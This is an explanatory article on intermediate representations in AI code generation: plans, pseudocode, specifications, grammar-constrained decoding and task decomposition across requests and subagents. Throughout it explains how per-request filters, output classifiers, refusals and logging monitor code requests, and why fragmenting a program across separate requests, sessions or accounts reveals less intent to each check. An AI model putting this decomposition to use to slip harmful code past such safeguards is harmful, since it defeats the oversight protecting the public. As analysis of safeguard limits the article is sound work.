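# Intermediate representations in AI code generation and the limits of filtering requests one at a time

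## What is an intermediate representation, and what does a per-request filter see?

In AI code generation, an intermediate representation is a structured description of a program that comes between the stated goal and the final code. It can be a plan, pseudocode (a program sketched in half-formal English) or a formal specification. A per-request filter is a safeguard that allows or blocks a request to the model based on that request alone. Such filters often rely on an intent classifier, a model that estimates whether a request serves a harmful purpose. Intermediate representations matter to these filters because the way a user lays out a program affects how much of it any one request describes.

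### How a model turns a request into code

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI coding service for a program that reads a month of invoices from a folder, adds up the amounts for each customer and emails her the totals. The service first splits her request into tokens, short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given this sequence, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The service draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the model as a function $\mathcal{M}: \mathcal{V}^* \to \Delta(\mathcal{V})$ from sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the next token.

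The probability of a whole program follows by multiplication. KC and Morrison (2023), in *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation*, treat the task as translation from a description $x$ into source code $y = y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Each factor depends on the request and on everything the model has written so far. If the model writes a plan first, the plan's tokens become part of that context and change the probabilities of all the code that follows. The formula doesn't guarantee a working program. KC and Morrison point out that the output may not even follow the programming language's grammar, so some systems restrict each step to tokens that the grammar allows. The formula also has no term for the program's purpose.

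Models learn these probabilities from very large collections of existing code. By repeatedly predicting the next token, they pick up syntax, structure and common coding patterns. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) distinguishes two widely used forms of this training. In the first, the model continues a program from left to right. In the second, called fill-in-the-middle, it recovers a missing stretch of code from the text on either side. A model trained the second way can supply one piece of a program that somebody else has mostly written, so a request for a fragment is an ordinary task for it.

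### Representation and decomposition

The term "intermediate representation" comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler rarely makes this translation in one step. It first rewrites the source in an internal form that is easier to analyse. In three-address code, a common form of this kind, each instruction performs roughly one operation, so that the line `total = price * quantity + shipping` becomes:

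```
t1 = price * quantity
t2 = t1 + shipping
total = t2
```

The compiler can now spot repeated calculations and remove them. A shared representation also reduces the number of programs engineers have to write. Translating five programming languages directly for four kinds of processor would take twenty translators, but with a shared representation, engineers need only five programs that produce it and four that translate it for the processors. For this to work, the representation has to keep all the information in the source, and it should not depend on any one language or processor.

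Researchers on neural code generation borrowed one of these structures directly, the abstract syntax tree, which represents a program as a tree with a node for each loop, assignment or expression. KC and Morrison describe models that generate such a tree node by node, after which the system converts it into source code. A plan or a page of pseudocode is a looser representation. A compiler starts from a finished program and must preserve what it does, whereas the person or model writing a plan starts from a request and must make decisions that the user never stated. For example, the bookkeeper did not mention cancelled invoices, so the plan's writer must decide whether to count them.

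Task decomposition means dividing a programming task into subtasks that people or models can do separately and then assemble. It differs from a representation, which is the form in which someone describes the program, and either can occur without the other. The bookkeeper could write the entire invoice program in pseudocode and receive all the code in a single answer. She could also ask on Monday for a function that reads an invoice and on Tuesday for one that sends an email, without a written plan. The two usually go together because the numbered steps of a plan are convenient places to divide the work.

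A request that contains a full plan gives a classifier more information about the program than a one-line description of what the user wants. But if the user keeps the plan to herself and sends its steps as separate requests, each request gives the classifier less information.

### The path of one request

The bookkeeper's request goes through several checks in the service. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes a typical order in which a classifier screens the request, the model may refuse it, and a classifier can then screen the answer. Large providers also keep records and review them later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

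How much these checks can read depends on what is sent with the request. A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an agent, a model that takes actions itself, such as running commands or editing files. The model can see the session's context. In a chat window, each new message is normally sent with the earlier messages of the session. Through an API, the interface by which another company's software calls the model, that software generally controls how much of the earlier exchange to send. The provider knows which customer made the call but may not know which person was behind it. Anthropic lets API customers choose whether to send an identifier for each end user.

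An **input classifier** reads the prompt before the model has written anything. For the invoice program, it has the bookkeeper's request and any earlier part of the session sent with it. It has no code to inspect yet, and nothing from last week's sessions or other accounts. A flag at this stage can lead to responses other than a block. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the option of adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives above the conversation, when a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page from the GPT-5.3-Codex period in early 2026, describes monitors that route high-risk traffic to a model with weaker cyber capabilities.

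**Trained refusal.** If the request gets through, the model may decline it, as its developers trained it to do. The model has access to the context of the session, including any code the user has pasted in. It usually has no access to the user's other sessions, although a little of that history can reach it indirectly. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into the model and switches it on for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. The model can therefore refuse a request from one user that it would answer for another.

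An **output classifier** can also read the generated code, though some read it without the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an answer can look harmless by itself but harmful beside its prompt. They replaced separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt, then reads the answer in small batches alongside the conversation while the model is still writing. Their classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not malicious code, but the design applies to either.

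Reading everything this closely takes a lot of computation, so providers run classifiers in stages. In one version Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier were tolerable because a flag led only to a second check. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

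After this check, the code leaves the service. The bookkeeper pastes it into a file, combines it with code from a colleague or another company's model, and runs it on her own computer. The classifiers cover none of these steps. In an agent run, the provider can observe more because the model's own actions pass through the service, but only until the run ends.

**Logging.** By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. With such records, a provider can run a stateful monitor, which uses information from earlier requests to judge later ones. Anthropic built one for its computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a computer for the user. The monitor summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries, and flags users whose activity looks harmful for human review. This is the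 first stage at which the bookkeeper's Monday and Tuesday requests could be examined together.

Related requests can be examined together only if records of them exist and carry a common label. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems then in use for these customers assessed each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several. The company previewed an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving its staff access to the content, and it now documents this as an option for customers who set up their own storage. OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model cannot connect certain API requests into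 one trajectory, because those requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The system card's threat model also includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

Judging requests by a longer history can also harm legitimate users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, explains that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off an entire organisation, or may cut off only the affected user if the organisation sends identifiers for its end users. In early 2026 OpenAI planned to apply most of its checks to single requests instead of accounts, because an account-level check could remove a developer's access to the stronger model until they applied for special access. By September it had widened the context of its monitors for users it considered high risk. A provider can combine the two approaches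 by judging most people one request at a time and using the longer history only for a few, but it then needs some earlier signal to identify those few.

### Measuring a filter

Four measures recur in research on these classifiers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
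| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests (or harmless users, if the filter judges users) that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the filter's flags are wrong, even though it flags only one harmless request in a hundred, because harmless requests are so much more common.

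Precision falls further as misuse becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are harmful and the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same, it catches 8 of the harmful requests and flags about 100 harmless ones, so precision drops to roughly 7%.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. The AUC also does not depend on how common misuse is, so a classifier with a high AUC can still have low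 precision when misuse is rare.

A provider cannot fill in the table for live traffic because nobody has labelled the requests. Cunningham and colleagues instead report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. Their system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, for the previous generation. If misuse is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. The flag rate does not measure recall, which researchers have to estimate from cases they already know to be harmful, such as attacks by recruited testers.

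Using the table also requires knowing which row each request belongs in. That is easy enough for the bookkeeper's full request. But suppose she asks only for a function that attaches every file in a folder to an email. An invoice program may need that function, and so may a program that steals documents. The filter has to judge the purpose of the whole program, but how much can a request for one part reveal about it?

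## How does an intermediate representation direct a code-generating model?

A request for one function is easier to judge if it comes with a plan for the whole program. Programmers write such plans, or have a model write them, because a plan can make the generated code more likely to work. How much a plan helps depends on its form and on whether its content is correct.

### One program in several forms

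Suppose a user keeps her expenses in a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. Each row holds a date, an amount and a category, and she wants to know how much she spent each month.

The loosest representation is a **natural-language solution sketch**, a few sentences or numbered steps that describe how to solve the problem:

1. Read the rows of the file.
2. Add each amount to the total for its month.
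3. Print the totals in date order.

The sketch specifies the order of the steps but leaves some of the program's behaviour open. For example, "month" could mean January 2026 or every January in the file.

**Pseudocode** lays out the same steps with the loops and variables of a program:

```
totals = empty table, every entry starting at 0
for each row in the file:
    month = year and month of row.date
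    add row.amount to totals[month]
for each month in totals, earliest first:
    print month and totals[month]
```

Whoever writes the third line has to decide whether to keep the years separate. The pseudocode still doesn't specify what to do with a row that has no amount.

A **structured specification** describes what the program must do and leaves the method to the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCoder*, use seven fields, which they adapted from the requirements documents of software engineers. For the expense file, the fields could contain:

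| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem background | The user wants to review her spending month by month |
| Functional requirements | Total the amounts for each year and month |
| Input requirements | CSV file with columns `date` (YYYY-MM-DD), `amount` and `category` |
| Output requirements | One line per month, earliest first, two decimal places |
| Test cases | 12.50 on 2026-01-05 and 7.50 on 2026-01-20 give `2026-01 20.00` |
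| External dependencies | Nothing beyond Python's standard library |
| Additional notes | Skip rows without an amount; refunds count as negative amounts |

From this specification a model could write:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
from decimal import Decimal

totals = defaultdict(Decimal)
with open("expenses.csv", newline="") as file:
    for row in csv.DictReader(file):
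        if row["amount"]:
            month = row["date"][:7]
            totals[month] += Decimal(row["amount"])

for month in sorted(totals):
    print(month, f"{totals[month]:.2f}")
```

The line `if row["amount"]` implements the note about missing amounts. Neither the sketch nor the pseudocode had an equivalent note. Only the background field records why the user wants the program, and the code would work just as well without that field.

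Another programming language can also serve as the representation. The model first solves the problem in this **pivot language**, then writes the program in the language the user wants, with the first solution still in its context. In an example from *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the task is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below some limit that are divisible by 11 or 13. When the model wrote the program directly in Rust, its code only checked whether each number contained a 7, so it counted 77 once instead of twice. When the model solved the task in C++ first, both the C++ program and the Rust program that followed counted every 7.

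A **domain-specific language** is a small language for one kind of task. A language for reports might express the whole expense program as `sum amount by month from "expenses.csv"`, which ordinary software would then run. These languages have so few rules that a system can easily check every token against them as the model writes.

### Restricting the output with a grammar

This checking is called grammar-constrained decoding. Suppose the model has written `sum amount by` and has three candidates for the next token: `each` with probability 0.5, `month` with 0.3 and `category` with 0.2. The grammar requires a column name or a time period after `by`, so the system sets the probability of `each` to zero. It then divides the other two probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

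$$P(\texttt{month}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.6 \qquad P(\texttt{category}) = \frac{0.2}{0.3 + 0.2} = 0.4$$

The system draws the next token from these new probabilities and repeats the procedure until the line is complete. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes how software such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines does this by tracking the current position in the grammar and working out which tokens may come next. Every finished output then follows the grammar, but the model may not finish, and the program may not do what the user asked. In the expense example, the model still chooses `category` 40% of the time, and the resulting program is valid but produces the wrong report.

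Masking, which removes forbidden tokens at each step, also distorts the probabilities of whole programs, because it ignores how likely the model is to complete a valid program after each remaining token. Suppose the mask leaves two tokens, `month` and `category`, to which the model originally gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Without the mask, the model would finish a valid line 90% of the time after `month` but only 20% of the time after `category`. If the system let the model write freely and discarded every invalid line, `month` would have a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and `category` 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. About 87% of the surviving lines would then use `month`, compared with 60% under the mask.

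*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that, in general, reproducing the model's own preferences among valid outputs requires weighting each token by the probability that the model eventually completes a valid output after it. Calculating that probability exactly means summing over all possible continuations, which is usually impractical. Ignoring it can cause large errors. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), masking gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/17. These numbers arise if a model writes five random bits and the grammar allows only 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. The mask permits either bit at the first step, so half of all outputs begin with 0, and after that 0 it permits only zeros.

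Forced tokens can also make the rest of the output worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that many steps in a rigid format leave only one legal token, such as a bracket or a quotation mark. If the model gave that token a low probability, it must continue from text it would rarely have produced on its own. Models can also repeat themselves endlessly. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes models that produce unlimited blank space in JSON, a common format for structured data, because the grammar allows it. Smaller models do this more often. Outlines avoids the problem by allowing only one space.

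Researchers have tried to correct the distortion without calculating every continuation. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes learning a correction once per grammar and reusing it for all later requests. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask but trains the model under it, with rewards for complete outputs, so that the model learns to choose tokens that lead to good results later.

### What a plan adds, and what a wrong plan costs

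A sketch, pseudocode or a specification imposes no mask, so the model remains free to ignore it. Without a plan, the model draws code $y$ from the distribution $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request. With a plan, it first draws a representation $z$ from $P(z \mid x)$ and then draws the code from $P(y \mid x, z)$. The probability of getting a particular plan together with a particular program is $P(z \mid x) \cdot P(y \mid x, z)$. Adding this up over all possible plans gives the probability of the program:

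$$P_{\text{plan}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

A real system doesn't calculate the sum. *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the model writes a single plan, taking the most probable token at each step, and then writes the code with both the request and the plan in its context. The code therefore depends on that one plan.

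Suppose a model writes a correct expense program 70% of the time without a plan. With a correct plan, it succeeds 90% of the time. With a plan that mistakenly adds January 2025 expenses to those of January 2026, it succeeds only 10% of the time, when it happens to ignore the mistake. If 80% of its plans are correct, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, slightly better than without a plan. If only 70% are correct, the rate falls to 66%, which is worse than without a plan. Planning improves the success rate only when more than 75% of the plans are correct.

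Both outcomes occur in experiments. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which the first program a model generates passes all the tests:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{program } i \text{ passes all its tests}]$$

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of plans on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 48.1% without plans and 60.3% with plans it wrote itself. A smaller OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it followed its own plans. It reached 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002, so it could follow a good plan even though it could not reliably write one.

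Better plans also helped the stronger model, whose score rose to 74.4% when the researchers supplied what they call ground-truth plans. A model wrote these plans by summarising the correct solution, so they may contain hints that nobody could have worked out from the request, and the 74.4% may overstate what better planning could achieve.

Li and colleagues tested more directly how errors in a specification affect the code. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to write a specification before its code, then replaced or altered the specification and left everything else unchanged. On xCodeEval, a set of competitive programming problems, the model's pass@1 was 14.7% with its own specification and 1.4% with one written for a different problem. A missing specification generally did less harm than a wrong one. On APPS, another set of programming problems,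 pass@1 was 17.0% with an empty specification and 13.2% with one that had altered constraints, such as a wrong numerical limit.

The link between plan and code is looser in models without this training. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examines 210 pairs of reasoning and code. When the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the programs still contained errors, and when the program was correct, the reasoning contained an error 11.9% of the time. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) introduces a benchmark that grades a model's reasoning separately, partly because correct code can follow from faulty reasoning. A safeguard that reads a plan to predict what a program will do faces the same problem, since the code may not follow the plan.

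### Which form works best?

Deng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these forms. They gave eleven models the HumanEval problems in five programming languages and changed only the prompts. The table shows pass rates in percent, averaged over the six models they class as having more than 10 billion parameters. These include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published their sizes. The last column gives the most successful of the four possible pivot languages.

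| Target language | No representation | Natural-language sketch | Pseudocode | Best pivot language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C++ | 46.4 | 47.9 | 41.1 | 44.8 (Python) |
| Go | 45.7 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 44.5 (Java) |
| Java | 54.0 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 54.2 (Go) |
| Python | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.1 | 57.3 (Rust) |
| Rust | 32.6 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 31.7 (Go) |

Only the natural-language sketch improved the average score in every language, by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Solving one more or one fewer problem changes a single model's score by 0.6 points. Of the twenty combinations of pivot and target language, eighteen scored lower than using no intermediate representation, and the other two gained at most 0.2 points.

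Individual models differed widely from these averages. A sketch lowered the pass rate of CodeLlama-7b, a small model from Meta, in all five languages, including by 7.3 points in Python. Pseudocode raised GPT-4's pass rate by 6.7 points in Java but lowered it by 14.6 in Rust. The evidence supports a short description in ordinary language as the safest choice when a user can change only the prompt, though the expected gain is small.

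Pivot languages may give poor results because they save the model no work. A full solution in C++ is roughly as hard to write as one in Rust, and any mistake in the C++ stays in the context. Jiang and colleagues make the same argument about detailed reasoning in prose, and their results fit it. Code-davinci-002 scored 53.9% when it first described the solution in detail, 60.3% when it first wrote a short numbered plan, and 61.5% when the plan was cut down to keywords. The score fell to 55.8% when the plan was a continuous paragraph instead of a list.

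Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*, trained Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on two million examples, each with a problem, a plan in Python-like pseudocode and an answer. On thirteen benchmarks, these models scored on average 25.1% higher, in relative terms, than the same models trained on the problems and answers alone. Models trained with pseudocode plans also did better than models trained with natural-language plans.

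To find out why, they measured how hard each part was for the model to predict. Their measure, the negative log-likelihood, is lower for text that the model finds more probable. Generating through a plan has two such costs, one for the plan and one for the answer:

$$-\log P(z \mid x) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

Without a plan, the model's loss on the answer was 0.689. A natural-language plan reduced this to 0.337, but the plan itself added a loss of 0.351, so the total was almost unchanged at 0.688. A pseudocode plan made the answer about as easy to predict and added only 0.237, for a total of roughly 0.58. The researchers suggest that pseudocode is more precise and that models have seen far more code than written plans during training. However, another model wrote all these plans with the answer in front of it, so the figures measure how easily a model can learn the format, not how well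 it plans for a new problem.

Wen and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Deng and colleagues than they seem to, because Wen and colleagues trained their models to use pseudocode and none of their thirteen benchmarks primarily tested code generation. The benchmarks mainly covered mathematics, logic puzzles, answering questions from several documents, following instructions and acting in a simulated household. A model may benefit from pseudocode after training on two million examples, but do worse when a prompt demands pseudocode without that training.

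### Structure, extra text or training?

An experiment that adds a plan usually adds something else too, which can account for part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues taught code-davinci-002 to plan by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, and its HumanEval score rose by 12.2 points. When the examples had the same problems and finished code but no plans, the score still rose by 4.5 points, to 52.6%. On an extended version of the benchmark, with over a hundred additional tests for each problem, the advantage of including plans in the examples shrank from 7.7 points to 2.0. This suggests that some of the planned programs had passed only because the original tests were lenient.

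Planning also made less difference when the model had more than one attempt. Given ten attempts, code-davinci-002 solved 75.0% of the problems without plans and 76.3% with them. It could already write most of the correct programs without a plan, and a plan made it more likely to produce one on the first attempt.

Some of the benefit may come just from a longer context. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve each problem twice in the same language, with its first answer in the context but no feedback on it. The second answers scored higher than direct ones by 20.1 points in Rust, 10.3 in C++ and 5.5 in Go. These gains were larger than those from a natural-language sketch, but the sketch did better in Java and Python. Results for the other model families were mixed.

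Deng and colleagues also checked whether a correct pivot solution led to a correct final program. The correlation was weak, and no stronger than the correlation between a model's direct answers in the two languages, which exists because some problems are easy in any language. They conclude that the extra text may help even when it is partly wrong. Its content still mattered to some models. When the researchers replaced the model's own pivot solution with a correct one, the GPT models' pass rate improved by 21.6% on average, compared with 3.5% for CodeLlama-70b.

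Li and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of structure from the effect of training. They had GPT-4o write specifications and programs for 20,000 problems, and kept the 13,532 examples in which the program passed its tests and a second model found that the request, specification and code agreed. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to favour those that score well. During reinforcement learning, the model practised writing code from a specification and using a specification to choose the better of two programs. For comparison, they trained the same model to write code directly, after free-form reasoning, or after a step-by-step plan.

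The main result is a gain in pass@1 of 5.2, 6.0 and 5.3 percentage points over the best of these unstructured alternatives on APPS, CodeContests and xCodeEval, respectively. In those tests, an agent framework called Specine let each model revise its program over five rounds. The specification model had also been trained to choose between programs, while the alternatives had not. The table shows the gain in percentage points with and without the revision rounds and this extra training.

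| Training of the specification model | Attempts | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing and choosing | Five rounds | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | Five rounds | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Writing and choosing | One | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Writing only | One | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

With equal training and a single attempt, the structured specification made almost no difference on two of the three benchmarks. Even the 2.4-point difference on xCodeEval is within the margin of error, since each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±3 points. CodeContests has only 165 test problems, so a gain of 3.0 points there means five more solved problems.

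The gains are larger over five rounds, plausibly because a specification gives the agent a fixed list of requirements to check each new version against, whereas a first draft is finished before anyone can check it. Still, about half the headline gain disappears when the model has not practised choosing between programs.

The specifications were more complete than the alternatives. Two software researchers, who did not know which method had produced which text, rated how fully each text covered the original requirements. The specifications averaged 4.55 out of 5, the step-by-step plans 3.68 and the free-form reasoning 3.42. The code did not improve by a comparable amount, at least with a model of this size.

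### Models that already reason before they answer

Most of these comparisons used models that are several years old or small by 2026 standards. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) tested a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 300 everyday programming tasks. The model scored 4.31 out of 5 when it wrote the code directly and 4.78 in a pipeline that first wrote pseudocode.

This is weak evidence for pseudocode itself. The pipeline also generated and ran tests, and the comparison does not separate their effect from the pseudocode's. GPT-5 awarded the scores, and one of its six criteria was how closely the code followed the pseudocode, which favours a pipeline built around pseudocode. The ratings were also generous. On the hardest tasks, human evaluators using the same criteria gave the pipeline's programs 4.69 out of 5 for correctness, although the test pass rate was only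 71%.

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user asks for a plan. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) gives QwQ and Qwen3 as examples. For these models, generating code directly is no longer clearly different from generating it through an intermediate representation, because the reasoning already serves as one. A separate plan therefore probably adds less, especially on easy problems. Plans already helped less on easy problems in 2023, when those of Jiang and colleagues raised pass@1 by 6 points on the 67 easiest HumanEval problems and by 19 points on the 43 hardest.

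A short plan may still be worthwhile because it uses few tokens. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that structured methods, including self-planning, reached 85% to 95% of the accuracy of long reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens. Long reasoning can also leave the user without a program. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) studies models that use up their output limit on reasoning before they have written the code.

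The plan can also come from a different model than the one that writes the code. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) treats planning and coding as separate abilities and studies which models are good at each. Separating them had already proved useful in 2023, when a stronger model's plans raised code-cushman-001's score by almost 11 points.

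## How is a large programming task split across requests?

Once a plan exists, several people or models can each write part of the code in answer to a separate request. Software teams have long divided programs this way. They settle the requirements, work out which parts depend on which, define an interface and tests for each part, write the parts, assemble them and test the result. Coding agents now follow the same steps, often sending the model new requests at each one.

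### From requirements to an assembled program

The bookkeeper's invoice program is small enough to show every step. A developer first asks her to settle what her request left open. She decides that cancelled invoices don't count and that the program should stop with an error message if it can't read a file. The developer then divides the program into six functions:

| Function | Receives | Returns | Calls |
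|---|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | folder | file names | none |
| `read_invoice` | file name | customer, amount, whether cancelled | none |
| `total_by_customer` | invoices | total for each customer | none |
| `format_report` | totals | text of the email | none |
| `send_email` | address, text | nothing | none |
| `run_report` | folder, address | nothing | the other five |

The last column amounts to a dependency graph, which shows which parts need which others. Five people or models can write the first five functions at the same time, and `run_report` comes last. If two functions called each other, there would be no such order, and someone would have to write them together or move their shared code into a third function.

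The middle columns give part of each function's interface, which is everything other code may rely on when it uses the function. A complete interface also specifies details such as whether an amount is in dollars or cents. Once the interface is fixed, the developer can write tests before the function exists. For example, a test can check that `total_by_customer` returns $20.00 when given one customer's invoices of $12.50 and $7.50 and a cancelled invoice of $5.00.

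Each author then writes their functions, and the developer puts them into one project. Integration tests run the program from end to end, for instance on a folder of three sample invoices for which the developer already knows what the email should contain.

### What the author of one part needs to know

Whoever writes `total_by_customer` needs its description, its interface, its tests and the project's general conventions, such as the version of Python. Writing a function that calls others also requires their interfaces. The writer doesn't need the code that reads the invoices, the address that receives the totals or the reason the bookkeeper wants them.

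Good design leaves these things out on purpose. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared a conventional and an unconventional way of dividing the same system. It concluded that designers should list the difficult decisions that are likely to change and build each module to hide one of them from the rest, a principle known as information hiding. They should almost never start from a flowchart of the processing steps. For example, if whoever writes the bookkeeper's other functions doesn't know that the invoices are PDFs, they can't write code that relies on that format. Only `read_invoice` then has to change if the invoices become spreadsheets.

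But an author who knows so little can't notice when the description is wrong. If the bookkeeper's refunds should reduce a customer's total and the description doesn't mention them, the author of `total_by_customer` has no way to find out.

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated this way of working when models still struggled with programs of more than a few steps. A model first writes a plan in ordinary language, then turns it into an indented outline of functions, each with a short description and, where possible, tests. For each function, a code model receives the name, arguments and description, along with the signatures and descriptions of any functions it calls. The prompt does not include the functions that call it. For a function that calls no others, the model therefore works from little more than one description.

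Parsel generates several versions of each function and uses tests to choose among them, starting at the bottom of the graph. If every function has tests, it can choose a version of one function before moving on to the next. If only the complete program has tests, Parsel must try the versions in combination. With six functions and eight versions of each, the model writes 48 versions in total, but they can form 8⁶ = 262,144 different programs.

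Parsel solved 25.5% of competition-level problems from APPS, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. When Zelikman and colleagues gave the same plans to the same code model but had it write whole Python programs, it solved 6% of a sample of 100 problems with an equal generation budget, so the written plan alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of Parsel's advantage plausibly comes from the many combinations of function implementations it can test with that budget.

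Parsel's gain on HumanEval was smaller when GPT-4 alone could also write about 32 programs per problem and use the same generated tests to pick one. Under those conditions, GPT-4 reached 85.1% with Parsel and 81.1% without it. Parsel helped most with longer programs. In a sample of the problems it solved, those that GPT-4 could not solve alone needed 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for the others.

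The division into functions was a weak point. One of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote outlines by hand for ten hard problems and solved five of them within six hours. When GPT-3 wrote the outlines, Parsel solved two. Models have improved greatly since then, but a poor division still limits what the writers of the parts can achieve.

### Specifications and task lists as files

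Current tools keep the results of each step in files. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, works with many coding agents. As GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) explains, the developer first describes what the program should do and why, and the agent expands this into a full specification. The developer then gives technical directions, which the agent uses to write a plan. Another command breaks the specification and plan into a list of tasks. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* also describes a "constitution" file of principles and constraints for the whole project.

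The task list is a practical form of the dependency graph. In the Mintlify-hosted version of the documentation, each task has an identifier and an exact file path, and the letter P marks tasks that can run in parallel because they involve different files and don't depend on unfinished work. The template in *Tasks* (2026) includes tests only if the specification explicitly calls for them.

Kiro, a development tool from Amazon, produces similar files for requirements, design and tasks. Its requirements follow a fixed pattern. In Kiro's example, when a user submits an invalid email format, the system shall display a validation error. According to Kiro's *Specs*, the tool works out which tasks depend on each other and runs them in "waves". The first wave contains every task without dependencies, and each later wave contains the tasks that earlier waves have made possible. For the invoice program,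 the five independent functions would form one wave and `run_report` the next.

In Spec Kit, the program's purpose belongs in the first file, the specification. A later task such as "write `total_by_customer` in `totals.py`" does not need to repeat it. The agent may still open the specification while working on the task, but a developer who copies the task into a separate chat window sends only the task.

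### Agents that delegate to other agents

Coding agents also divide work without being asked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can hand a task to a subagent, which is a separate run of the model with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts without the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has read. The main agent writes it a summary of the task. Most subagents also load the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of its files, but two built-in ones, for searching code and researching plans, skip both. When the subagent finishes, only its result returns to the main conversation.

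Splitting work among subagents saves context space and money. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* points out that everything an agent reads stays in its context, which slows it down and raises the cost. Many side tasks, such as finding a project's shared function for formatting dates, don't need the full context. When phases of work share a lot of context, Anthropic advises staying in the main conversation. It also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

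Subagents can create further subagents, up to five levels below the main conversation. By the last level, the user's goal has passed through five delegation messages, each of which can omit anything the next agent doesn't need.

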